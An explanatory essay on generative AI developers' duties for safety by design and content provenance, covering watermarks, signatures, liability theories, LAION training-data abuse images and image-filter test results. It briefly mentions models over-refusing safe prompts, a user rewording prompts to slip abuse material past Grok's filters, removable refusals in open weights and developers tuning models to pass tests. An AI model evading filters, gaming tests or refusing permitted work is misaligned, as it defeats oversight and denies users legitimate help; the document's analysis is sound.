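# Developer responsibility for safety by design and content provenance in generative AI

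## How generated content is made, and who handles it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video after training on large collections of existing material. Much of its output can pass for human work or for a recording of a real event. People use it for advertising, illustration and homework, and also for fraud, sexual abuse and political deception. Debate about what the companies behind these systems owe the public centers on safety by design and provenance. Safety by design means building protection against foreseeable harm into a product before release, which can stop the product from generating a harmful picture. Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it has changed. People who later see a picture can use this information to help find out how it was made.

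### One picture, from training data to viewer

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from NIST, the US government's standards agency, divides the life of generated content into creation, publication and consumption, with different people in control at each stage. Suppose someone asks a picture app for a realistic photograph of their city's main railway station under a metre of water.

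Long before the request for that picture, a developer, the organisation that trains the model, gathered a very large set of captioned images. Developers often copy these from the web. Training then adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it could produce images to fit a caption. Choosing the training images is the developer's earliest chance to prevent harm. For instance, a model is more likely to produce sexual images of children if its training data contained such images. NIST points out that a model trained without them can still combine what it learned from innocent pictures of children with what it learned from sexual pictures of adults.

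Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture that matches the user's prompt. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests and can add a mark of origin during generation or just after it. The developer also decides how to release the model. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can check every request, but one that publishes open weights (parameters that anyone can download and run) gives that control to whoever downloads them, who can usually switch off the marking software too.

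The app may belong to the developer or to another company that pays for access to the model. Both companies can be "providers" under the EU's AI Act, which uses the term for whoever places the model, or a system built on it, on the market. The app's operator handles both the prompt and the finished picture, and can filter both. The best time to record the picture's origin is when it is generated, because the operator knows for certain that it is synthetic, which model made it and when, while anyone who handles it later lacks that first-hand knowledge.

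The user may then post the file untouched, crop it, retouch it, or take a screenshot, which leaves any attached record behind. They also choose the caption, which can present the same picture as speculation ("What our station could look like by 2080") or as a current event ("Happening now"). Someone who makes pictures for fun is a user, while a publisher or advertising agency that uses a generative system professionally is a deployer and can tell its audience what it has done. Under EU law, providers mark content with machine-readable signals, and deployers label certain content for people. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* follows the same division.

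A platform, such as a social network or a search engine, distributes what others have made. It usually knows how an uploaded picture was made only from what it can extract from the file. It can look for marks and turn them into labels, compare uploads with a database of known abusive images, and remove what breaks its rules. Many platforms also strip the descriptive data from uploaded files, which can destroy evidence of their origin. They do this partly to protect the people who upload them, since a photograph's data may include where and when it was taken. According to IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), a guide from a standards body for the news media, LinkedIn displays an icon on images that arrive with a valid record of origin but strips the record from the copy it shows, so a reader who saves that copy cannot check the record elsewhere.

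The viewer comes last and has the least information: a picture, a caption, an account name and perhaps a label. They can run the file through a checking tool, if they know one exists, and they can decide not to share the picture. By then it is too late to record the picture's origin at first hand. If the app's operator recorded nothing, or the user or platform removed the record, the viewer has to rely on other clues.

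These roles describe activities, and one company may perform several. Google trains the Gemini models and runs an app on them, which attaches both a signed record and a watermark to the images it generates. Google also makes Pixel phones, which can attach records to camera photographs. It highlights AI edits in Google Photos and uses the same kind of record on YouTube to identify footage from a camera. IPTC lists all of these among current uses of the technology. A company in that position can carry a record from generation to the viewer's screen without anyone else's cooperation, at least while the picture stays on its own services. A laboratory that only trains models cannot do this. Smaller organisations may also have more than one role. A newspaper that prints a generated illustration is a deployer, and if its website lets readers post pictures, it is also a platform.

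### Where safety by design came from

The idea of safety by design comes from product safety. In eSafety's *Safety by Design*, Julie Inman Grant, who heads Australia's online safety regulator, compares the internet with the car. The campaign to put seatbelts in every car began more than fifty years ago, and drivers now take seatbelts, airbags and anti-lock brakes for granted. Inman Grant argues that technology companies should give users' safety the same priority that makers of food, toys and cars do, instead of launching products quickly and repairing them later, as the industry had habitually done.

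The regulator, known as eSafety, began work on the initiative in 2018, consulting technology companies, charities, parents and young people. The initiative has three principles. Under "service provider responsibility", a company should name the people accountable for safety, assess in writing what harm its product could enable, and take steps to "engineer out" misuse. In eSafety's words, "the burden of safety should never fall solely upon the user". "User empowerment and autonomy" covers tools that let people protect themselves, with the safest settings on by default. Under "transparency and accountability", companies should publish figures on abuse and on how well their safety measures work.

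Moderation, the older approach, deals with one item at a time after someone has posted it, and often only after someone has complained, by which time other people may have copied it. Howell (2026), in *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World*, distinguishes safety by design by its timing, with companies acting through design and governance before a problem appears instead of retrofitting safeguards afterwards. The two approaches overlap, however, as the steps that eSafety recommends include moderation procedures, channels for complaints and arrangements for working with the police. A company that designs for safety still expects some failures and prepares for them before launch.

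The principles mostly cover platforms and services, where the danger comes from what users do to one another. With generative AI, the company's own product makes the harmful item, so prevention can begin much earlier, with the training data. eSafety's *Generative AI*, a position statement, recommends safety measures at every stage of the product's life, with roles for downstream services, regulators, researchers and the public alongside developers. In a later submission on government plans for AI rules, eSafety (2024) described the work as assessing harms, designing products to prevent misuse, and constantly monitoring for unexpected harm after release. The regulator had a practical reason for urgency, as it received its first reports of sexually explicit content generated by students in the same month that it announced its advice in *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative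 AI*. Removing such images after they have spread through a school does little to repair the harm.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Most methods of tracing content rely on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and the same file always gives the same hash. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel of the station picture gives a completely different string, which makes it good for detecting tampering. A perceptual hash leaves out fine detail, so a resized or recompressed copy gives the same string or a similar one. That makes it good for finding copies, although two unrelated pictures occasionally match.

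A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The signer holds two matching keys, which are very long numbers, and keeps one private while publishing the other. To sign the station picture, the app computes a cryptographic hash of the picture together with the record of its origin, then uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature fits the file. The check fails if someone has altered the picture or the record since signing. A stranger could still create a pair of keys and claim to be a well-known company, so an organisation called a certificate authority confirms who owns a public key, much as it does for secure websites.

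### Four ways to trace a picture

Metadata is information that accompanies content, such as the date, the device and the editing history. Anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata without leaving a trace. Signed metadata shows who vouches for the record of a file's history and whether anything has changed since they signed it, but this information is lost if someone strips the record from the file. The leading standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition, which calls its records Content Credentials.

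A watermark here means an imperceptible pattern in the content itself, whether in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. (Visible logos are also called watermarks.) A detector that knows a developer's pattern can check whether content contains it. Developers tend to use their own schemes, so one company's detector will generally miss another's mark. Watermarks can survive handling that strips metadata, but they hold far less information. Some show only that the mark is present. Others contain an identifier that a checking tool can use to look up a fuller record in a database. This lookup may recover signed metadata that a platform removed from a picture.

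In fingerprinting, a company computes a compact description of a picture, usually a perceptual hash, and stores it in a database so that it can later identify copies. This doesn't alter the picture. Platforms have long used the method to find known images of child abuse, and a company that generates pictures can use it on its own output. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, distinguishes fingerprinting from logging, in which the company records each instance of generation. Both methods require somebody to maintain the database and keep it secure, and a picture that was never entered will produce no match.

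Forensic detection is for content with no mark and no stored copy. A forensic detector looks for traces that generation tends to leave, such as reflections that do not fit the light, odd regularities among the pixels or, in text, unusually predictable wording. It estimates whether the content resembles a generator's output, and its estimates become less reliable as generators improve. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, calls detection a game of cat and mouse for that reason.

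### Two kinds of error

A digital signature either verifies or does not, but stolen keys and careless certificate authorities can make it unreliable. Watermark detectors, fingerprint matching and forensic detectors work with probabilities. They can produce false positives, such as reporting a watermark in a picture that has none, and false negatives, such as missing a watermark that is there.

A detector's small error rate can be misleading when most content is unmarked. In a hypothetical case, a platform checks 10,000 watermarked pictures and a million unmarked ones. Its detector finds 9,000 of the marked pictures and has a false positive rate of 1%, so it also wrongly reports a mark in 10,000 unmarked ones. A picture that sets off the detector is therefore more likely to be unmarked than marked.

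The platform can require stronger evidence before the detector reports a mark. If that cuts the false positive rate to 0.01%, only 100 false alarms remain. The detector will probably also miss more marked pictures, but even if it now finds only 8,000, about 99% of its reports are correct. NIST notes that some researchers therefore set the false positive rate very low and then measure how much generated content a detector still catches. The right balance depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. A missed mark on a holiday picture may matter little, but a false alarm from a forensic detector can lead a university to accuse an honest student of cheating.

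### Origin and truth

None of these techniques tests whether content is true. A press photographer's picture of a 2019 flood may carry a valid signature and still deceive viewers if it is captioned "Happening now". A signature can also be valid when the signer is mistaken or lying. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), valid provenance does not prove that content is true, and how far to believe the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. An artificial origin does not make a picture false either. A generated diagram of the heart in a school textbook may be accurate. Much content is now a mixture of real and generated material, such as a photograph from which someone has used AI to remove a passer-by.

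There is less agreement about what a missing record means. The NSA and its partners advise that media should not automatically lose credibility for lacking provenance information, since people may withhold it for privacy or use tools that cannot add it. IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. The agencies' position is stronger for now, because adding a record is voluntary and platforms routinely strip records out, so authentic photographs will often lack one.

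A sexual image of a real person, generated without that person's consent, may carry a valid signature, an intact watermark and a clear label. Investigators could trace it within minutes to the app that made it, but the victim would still have suffered the abuse. Only a safeguard that acts before or during generation could have prevented it, and the developer and whoever runs the app control those safeguards.

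## Arguments for and against making developers responsible

A company does not automatically have a duty to install a safeguard just because it could. Most arguments about developer responsibility adapt older ones from law and economics about who should pay for preventable harm. Their strength depends largely on the kind of duty proposed. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Regulation can also require precautions before anyone gets hurt. Some objections that defeat strict liability for developers do not defeat a duty of reasonable care.

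### Why the duty might belong to developers

The classic argument for making developers responsible draws on the work of Guido Calabresi, an American scholar who helped found the economic analysis of law. He argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions by placing the loss on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider". On this view, if developers can prevent harmful output more cheaply than anyone else, they should bear the loss it causes.

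Negligence requires a harder calculation. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula under which a defendant is negligent for skipping a precaution if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. Suppose a filter costs $500,000 a year and would prevent 100 abusive pictures that each do $20,000 of damage. A developer who leaves it out is negligent, since the filter would have prevented $2 million of damage. To reach that answer, however, a court has to put a price on humiliation. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* (2008), explain that under Calabresi's test the court only has to decide who was best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. They describe a Venetian case from 2003 in which a girl fell against the glass wall of a school gym. The court put the loss on the education authorities, who could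 have fitted unbreakable glass, while the girl could have protected herself only by giving up the class.

Whether a developer resembles the school depends on the harm. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a chatbot that gives false medical information. The developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the app's operator could have added warnings, a platform could have labelled the text and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these was cheapest. The paper suggests looking first to developers and app operators for unpredictable failures, to users for deliberate misuse, and to the whole chain for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use an economic model to study false statements that an AI model presents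 as fact. They find that the best rule can change as the technology evolves, and that making operators liable helps only if it leads them to monitor the system.

Developers also know their models best, because they choose the training data and see test results that outsiders do not. If a duty should go to whoever can discover the danger, it should go to them. But Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects the threat of lawsuits to give developers a reason not to investigate risks or publish what they find, at a time when society relies on them to do both. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance, with negligence law as a supplement. Under this proposal, the duty would stay with developers but take a different form.

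A third argument is based on the developer's position in the supply chain. Many apps may run on one model, so a weakness in the model can affect all of them. A fix to the model can also reach them all, so one developer can do work that would otherwise fall to hundreds of app companies. However, the developer's mistakes can spread in the same way. *The Conscience Fallacy (2026)* observes that in most institutions several people handle an important decision and can catch one another's errors, whereas a model merges much of that judgment into a single set of weights. An ambiguous instruction about what to refuse then affects every app at once unless something downstream catches it. This risk is a good reason for apps to have their own checks in addition to the developer's safeguards, which are still needed.

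The argument from profit dates back at least to Powell v. Fall, an English judgment of 1880. It held that anyone who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage, and that if the profits cannot cover the damage, the machine does the public more harm than good. By the same reasoning, a developer that earns money from a generator should compensate its victims. Ramakrishnan replies that developers do not collect all the benefits of their products. A patient whose doctor reaches the right diagnosis with a model's help gains far more than the developer earns. If the developer must pay for every harm while earning only a fraction of the good, it will withhold some useful features. Defenders of strict liability, including the economist Steven Shavell, answer that governments can subsidise beneficial activities. But a general subsidy would still leave the developer with a reason to refuse any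 request that was useful but risky. Ramakrishnan's objection is strong for medical advice but weak for nude pictures of people who never agreed to them, since there is little public benefit to lose.

The people harmed by generative AI often do not use it, so they cannot protect themselves by changing a setting or cancelling a subscription. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI (2025)*, a study of real incidents, found that the benefits go mostly to users, while non-users bear many of the gravest harms, including harm to their mental health and civil liberties. *From Celebrities to Anyone (2026)*, a study of the forum 4chan, examined "nudification", the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a nude one, and concluded that virtually anyone whose photographs others can reach may become a target. The argument that somebody else must take precautions if the victims cannot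 is convincing, but "somebody else" could equally mean the user, the app's operator or the platform. It supports a duty on developers only in combination with an argument about cost or control.

The last argument for making developers responsible concerns competition. Safeguards cost money and turn some customers away, and the people they protect are often not customers. A careful firm can therefore lose business to a careless one, which gives every firm a reason to do less than it thinks right. A legal duty that applied to all firms would remove the careless firm's advantage. Voluntary promises cannot do this because firms can decline to make them. In April 2024 ten companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to building protections against child sexual abuse material into their generative products (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading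 Tech Companies*), but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was not among them. However, Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where a market is easy to enter, legal rules that bind only established firms may shift activity to less scrupulous ones.

### Why it might not

Opponents often argue that a general-purpose product is a neutral tool with many lawful uses, and that because the user alone chooses a criminal one, only the user should answer for it. In January 2026, as people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of others, one of Elon Musk's supporters wrote that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen for bad writing. VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users* (2026) records Musk's reply that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July, xAI sued a user, alleging that he had opened accounts under false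 identities and reworded his prompts to get abuse material past Grok's filters. The AI researcher Andrew Ng holds a more careful version of this view, that liability should attach to specific applications built for customers and never to the underlying model.

Some cases favour the view that developers owe nothing for misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly anyone would make the developer pay for the theft, just as American courts have not required car dealers to check that their customers hold a driving licence. Yet Ramakrishnan calls the conclusion that developers owe nothing for misuse "indefensible". The programming example is a reason to reject strict liability, but it does not excuse a developer who foresaw a particular abuse and could have prevented it at little cost. The comparison with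 a pen is also poor, because an image generator supplies the body, the pose and the lighting, drawing on what its developer trained it to produce. According to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* (2026), xAI stresses in its own lawsuit that Grok repeatedly refused the man. By making that argument, xAI concedes that a developer can build refusals into the product, but whether it built them well enough remains an open question.

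A second objection is that developers usually can't see the context in which content is used. The same invented speech by a politician may be satire on a comedy site and deception on a fake news page. A publisher knows its audience and a platform can see how a post spreads, so both are better placed to act than the developer. Jack Solowey, writing for the Cato Institute in 2024, argued that a brokerage using a generic model has a compliance department and is far more likely than the developer to be able to prevent breaches of securities law. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks the developer or adviser may well be the cheapest cost avoider when an AI gives negligent financial or legal advice. The two positions are compatible if general tools are treated differently from products sold to give advice.

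However, a company that knows the context also needs to know the weaknesses of the model it has bought. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI (2026)* gives three reasons why it may not: suppliers keep information about risks confidential, a supplier may be unaware of a risk it has created, and some risks arise only when components from different suppliers interact. Moreover, anyone can tell that a sexual image of a child is harmful without studying the audience.

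The displacement argument is that safeguards don't stop abuse, because a user refused by one generator will go to another that accepts the request, and only honest users will notice the safeguards. The market for nudification gives this some support. Deepfake Watch describes an investigation that traced the nudification supply chain through open-weight models, European servers and local payment agents, and found that copies of the software reappear after a takedown. The 4chan study found that users there relied mainly on two families of open models, Stable Diffusion and Wan.

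In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson rejects the moral side of this argument. He points out that "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" would excuse each possible wrongdoer in turn, leaving nobody responsible for anything. That settles who deserves blame, but a safeguard that changed nothing would still waste money, so it also matters how many people would switch to another tool. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of intimate images on the social network X, notes that generative AI may amplify abuse by lowering its cost and the skill it takes. If lower barriers bring in more abusers, higher ones should keep some out, even though determined users will find another tool. Switching is most plausible where open-weight models are easy to get and use.

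Safeguards can also block things that people have a right to make. A model that can draw naked bodies is useful to painters and medical illustrators as well as abusers. A developer cannot tell what each user intends, so one who is liable for abuse will refuse all these users. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy predicts that companies afraid of libel suits will limit output that names real people, because juries struggle to tell strong expert evidence from weak and a trial is expensive even for the winner. Ramakrishnan argues that if a developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer about safe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves, the model will "clam up far more often than is desirable". Language models already refuse some clearly safe prompts only because the prompts mention a sensitive subject.

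A narrower duty would meet much of this objection. Under negligence, the developer is liable for the answer about medicine only if giving it was unjustified. A ban on generating sexual images of children restricts very little lawful speech. A duty to prevent misleading pictures would restrict a great deal, because the developer would have to separate lies from jokes. US federal courts have already blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, partly to protect parody and satire.

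Another worry is that fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. A required testing programme that costs $2 million would take 0.02% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 40% from one that earns $5 million. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that extensive testing rules can concentrate the market for this reason. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball predicts that liability could bring the dynamism of the software industry "to a dramatic halt". His forecast applies better to broad liability than to a few specified precautions. It makes more sense for lawmakers to scale audits and paperwork to a company's size than to exempt small firms entirely. The basic protections would still apply to every company, because a small firm's model can turn a person's photograph into a fake nude as well as a large firm's can.

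Finally, companies may comply with a formal duty without protecting anyone. Officials can count tests and reports more easily than harms that never happened, so companies will improve whatever officials count. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a developer might tune its model to pass a required test without making it safer, and that an unenforceable rule may be worse than none because it creates an illusion of oversight. This is a serious objection to badly designed duties. Outside testers can reduce the problem by trying prompts the developer has not seen, and regulators can spend more on detection, since the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity.

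### The problem of many hands

Since several parties could prevent most harms, the obvious compromise is to share the duty, but each party may then leave the work to the others. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later listed it as the first of four barriers to accountability in computing, followed by treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the idea to machine learning. Often no one in a company is responsible for every decision about a system, different teams build its parts, and those parts depend on other companies' software.

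Dividing responsibility for safety can make AI systems less safe. A law might require the developer to take care over training, the app's operator over prompts and the platform over uploads. Each could do its part competently while nobody tests whether an abusive request can get through all three. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain (2026)* draws on Widder and Nafus's earlier interviews with engineers to describe how this happens: people accept responsibility for the components they control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

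Blame can also shift to people who deserve less of it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in cases where generative AI was involved in accidental harm. Each person judged two cases, dividing the fault among the victim, the user, the company running the system and the AI itself. About 36% gave some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked for the fault to be divided again without it. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user, rather than all of it going to the company, in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. The participants were online volunteers reading short descriptions, and none of the cases involved deliberate abuse, so the figures may not apply to real trials about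 faked pictures.

The division matters because it can decide how much a victim receives. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a victim who loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault, with a rich defendant at 1% and a poorer one at 98%. Under proportionate liability, the rich defendant owes only $1,000, and if the other has no money, the victim gets nothing more. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $99,000 from the rich defendant, who must then try to recover the other defendant's share. The researchers suggest this rule for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. It is harsh on a company that played a small part in the harm, but it gives every company a reason to find out what the others are doing.

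*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* reaches a similar view from the economics of accidents. When several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in preventing it. Thompson proposes that an organisation should name, in advance, people who must watch for structural faults and get them corrected. They need enough knowledge to see the faults and enough independence to report them, and it is clear who is to blame if they neglect the job. Assigning this role is easier inside one company than across a supply chain, where no single person has authority over the developer, the app and the platform.

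### Who could have stopped a faked intimate image?

Suppose a student copies a classmate's holiday photo, uploads it to a picture app and asks for a nude version. The app's operator pays a developer for access to a model on the developer's servers. The student then posts the result on a social network.

| | Could foresee | Could control | Could afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That some users would ask for such pictures, but not which users | Training data, refusals, and which apps may use the model | A large fixed cost, spread over every app |
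| App's operator | The same risk, and a near certainty if the app advertises undressing | The upload, the prompt and the finished picture | Filters for one service, though a small firm may have to buy them in |
| Student | The harm to this classmate | Whether to make the picture and whether to post it | Restraint, which is free, but probably not compensation |
| Platform | That some uploads would be intimate images without consent | How far the picture spreads | Matching known images more easily than judging new ones |
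| Classmate | Nothing specific | Almost nothing once the photograph is online | Only precautions such as never sharing photographs |

The student is the most to blame, and giving companies a duty doesn't change that. But punishment comes after the classmate has suffered, and the student is unlikely to have the money to compensate them. Among the companies, the app's operator could have stopped this picture most easily because it handled both the photograph and the request, while the platform could act only after the picture existed.

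The developer's duty matters most when the operator does not want to prevent misuse. An app that sells fake nude images will not turn away its customers, but a developer that hosts the model can refuse the requests or cut the app off. The developer loses that power if the operator runs downloaded weights on its own machines, which makes precautions before release more important. App stores can also intervene in such cases. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole (2026)*, which maps the technologies behind these images, cites a January 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project that found nudification apps widely available from Apple and Google.

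The case for overlapping duties is therefore good here, because the abuse is foreseeable, each company controls a different step, and none has to weigh a legitimate use of the finished picture. If the classmate is a child, the picture also falls within the category for which Curl and Rozenshtein think joint and several liability may be appropriate.

### Preventing harm and marking output

Arguments for a duty to prevent harmful output do not automatically support a duty to mark output, or vice versa. The first duty applies to a small share of what people generate, while the second applies to all of it, including birthday cards and landscapes.

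The argument from knowledge is stronger for marking content than for preventing harm. To prevent harm, a developer has to guess what a user intends, whereas a generator's operator already knows that the output is synthetic. Labelling for people depends on how someone uses the content, so EU law leaves it to deployers. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the EU's draft code of March 2026 allowed deployers lighter treatment of artistic and fictional works.

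The argument that victims cannot protect themselves supports marking AI-generated content much less than it supports safety by design, because a fake nude picture of a classmate harms the classmate even if it is marked. Marking helps more when the harm comes from people believing the image, as with a forged news photograph. The argument that generative AI is a neutral tool is only a weak objection to marking. A pen maker could deny all responsibility for forged letters and still accept a rule that its ink must be traceable.

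Displacement affects the two duties differently. A refusal that deters only some abusers still prevents some abuse, even if the rest turn to other generators. If only some generators mark their pictures, the marks still identify those pictures, but viewers learn little from a missing mark, and people who want to deceive have the most reason to choose a generator that adds none. Curl and Rozenshtein raise this problem in relation to open models, and add that determined users can remove watermarks.

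Marking does not stop anyone from making a picture, so most of the objection about art and research does not apply to it, although a mark can burden the person whose work carries it. In the United States, developers can also object that a marking rule violates the First Amendment by compelling them to speak. That objection does not defeat every disclosure rule; in 1985, the Supreme Court accepted certain compelled disclosures in lawyers' advertisements.

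## Safeguards built into training and release

Companies can try to prevent harmful output at several points, from choosing the training data to reporting abuse after release. Every safeguard lets some cases through, so large companies use several in sequence. Child sexual abuse material is a good test of how well these safeguards work, because almost everyone agrees that a system should never produce it.

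In April 2024, Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology, announced shared principles for child safety (Thorn, 2024). Thorn named nine companies that had committed to them: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. All Tech Is Human counted ten, and Amazon and Invoke were on the list by March 2025. During development, companies should keep abuse material out of the training data and repeatedly test what the model can produce. They should release it only after evaluating it for child safety, and then maintain its protections as new forms of misuse appear. Each company also promised to publish its progress.

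### Choosing and cleaning the training data

Before training, a developer tries to remove dangerous files from a dataset of millions or billions. It can compare each file's hash with those of known abuse images, and look for new abuse images with a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a file is to belong to a given category.

The best-known failure at this stage involved LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to web images with their captions. Developers trained the popular Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of it. In the Stanford Internet Observatory study *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) used cryptographic and perceptual hashes to find copies of known abuse images among the linked images. Thiel then searched for the "nearest neighbours" of suspect images, meaning those that a computer represents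 with similar numbers, and used classifiers to find further candidates. According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped to check the findings, so they did not depend on Stanford's software alone.

DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023) reported that the search found more than 3,200 suspected images and that outside bodies confirmed over 1,000 of them. That is about one suspected image for every 1.6 million links. A random sample of 100,000 images would probably have contained none of them, so spot checks are unlikely to find such material. The true number may well have been higher, since hashes detect only images already known to investigators and classifiers miss some of the rest.

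LAION, the nonprofit behind the list, took its datasets offline in December 2023. 404 Media reported that public chats showed its leaders had known earlier that such material might be in their data. Withdrawing the list did not affect the copies that others had downloaded or the models they had trained. The Stanford group therefore wanted anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned. It also wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, Fortune (2023) reported. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned replacement, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists supplied by child protection groups and the Stanford researchers.

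Even if developers removed all abuse material from the training data, a model could still combine innocent pictures of children with adult pornography, a risk that NIST noted. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) therefore asks developers to address training sets that contain both. Metaphysic, a visual effects company, separates sexual content from depictions of children and takes its data from film studios that guarantee the consent of the people shown. A general-purpose developer that copies billions of images from the web cannot get consent in this way, and removing every image of a child or every nude would make the model worse at family pictures or medical drawing. The charity Thorn adds in its review of the first year (2025) that ordinary pornography filters may miss abuse material, so developers need specialised tools and expert reviewers.

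### Training the model to refuse

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on many example requests paired with the responses it should give. The model then answers a request, refuses it or offers a safer version of what the user wanted. With image generators, a language model often receives the user's request first, and the developer can train that language model to decline or rewrite the request.

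A model learns from examples to refuse harmful requests, so it can fail to refuse a harmful request that differs from those examples, or refuse an innocent one that resembles them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals. When the developer keeps the model on its own servers, good filters may hide the fact that the model itself refuses poorly, so OpenAI ran the safety tests in its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* on the language model alone, with the surrounding safeguards switched off.

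Image generators that soften risky requests fail less badly than those that block them, because they may still produce a fairly mild picture when their filters miss something. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compared two generators, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, on a benchmark of risky prompts. Nano Banana Pro tended to soften the request and draw something milder, and its results were safe 52% of the time. Seedream tended either to block a request or to let it through unchanged, and its results were safe 40% of the time. When a prompt got past Seedream's filters, the picture was often extremely toxic.

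### Checking prompts and outputs

A prompt filter either passes the user's text and any uploaded picture to the generator or blocks them. OpenAI describes its filtering in the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with an image generator in September. A language model first compares the request with the company's rules. A second model, trained to reason about intent, then examines the text and pictures before they reach the generator. OpenAI also analyses uploaded pictures and prompts together, since a harmless photograph and a harmless-looking instruction can produce an abusive edit when combined.

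Prompt filters save the computation needed to generate a harmful image, but they have to predict the result from the request alone. They can miss a harmful request in unfamiliar wording or block a teacher who asks for a poster about preventing abuse.

An output filter examines the finished picture and either shows it to the user or withholds it. It can catch harmful pictures however the user phrased the request, including those produced by accident from an innocent request. But a newly generated picture has no entry in any hash database. OpenAI's guide for app companies, *Build with child safety in mind*, therefore lists hash matching for known abuse images and classifiers for new ones. A classifier has to assess whether an imaginary person looks like a child, and even careful human reviewers may disagree about this because the person has no real age.

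### How often the filters are wrong

As with watermark detectors, a filter that catches more harmful content will usually also block more harmless content. OpenAI (2025) tracked both errors for the image generator it released in March 2025. Outside testers tried to get round the safeguards, and the company turned thousands of their conversations into automated tests. The "not_unsafe" measure covered harmful pictures that got through, and "not_overrefuse" covered harmless requests that the system refused.

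The September 2026 card gives only the first kind of error. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and sorted the outcomes into safe pictures, blocked attempts and harmful pictures that a user would have seen. The table shows some results for Sunburst, one of the two versions of the model. Its last column gives the harmful pictures as a share of all attempts that ended in either a block or a harmful picture.

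| Type of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Harmful picture shown | Share that got past the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |

The overall figure of 1.09% makes the filters look better than they are, because most of the prompts led to a safe picture anyway. Among the remaining attempts, nearly one in twenty got through, and for wrongdoing it was more than one in five. These shares may be too low, since some of the blocked attempts might have ended in a safe picture. The checks were much stricter on sexual content, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for sexual images of children.

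The sample was also small. The percentages for sexual prompts could come from as few as 193 prompts, with one failure by Sunburst, two by the other new version and four by the previous model. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the old and new models in how many harmful pictures users would have seen. It also warns that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply only to this fixed set of prompts.

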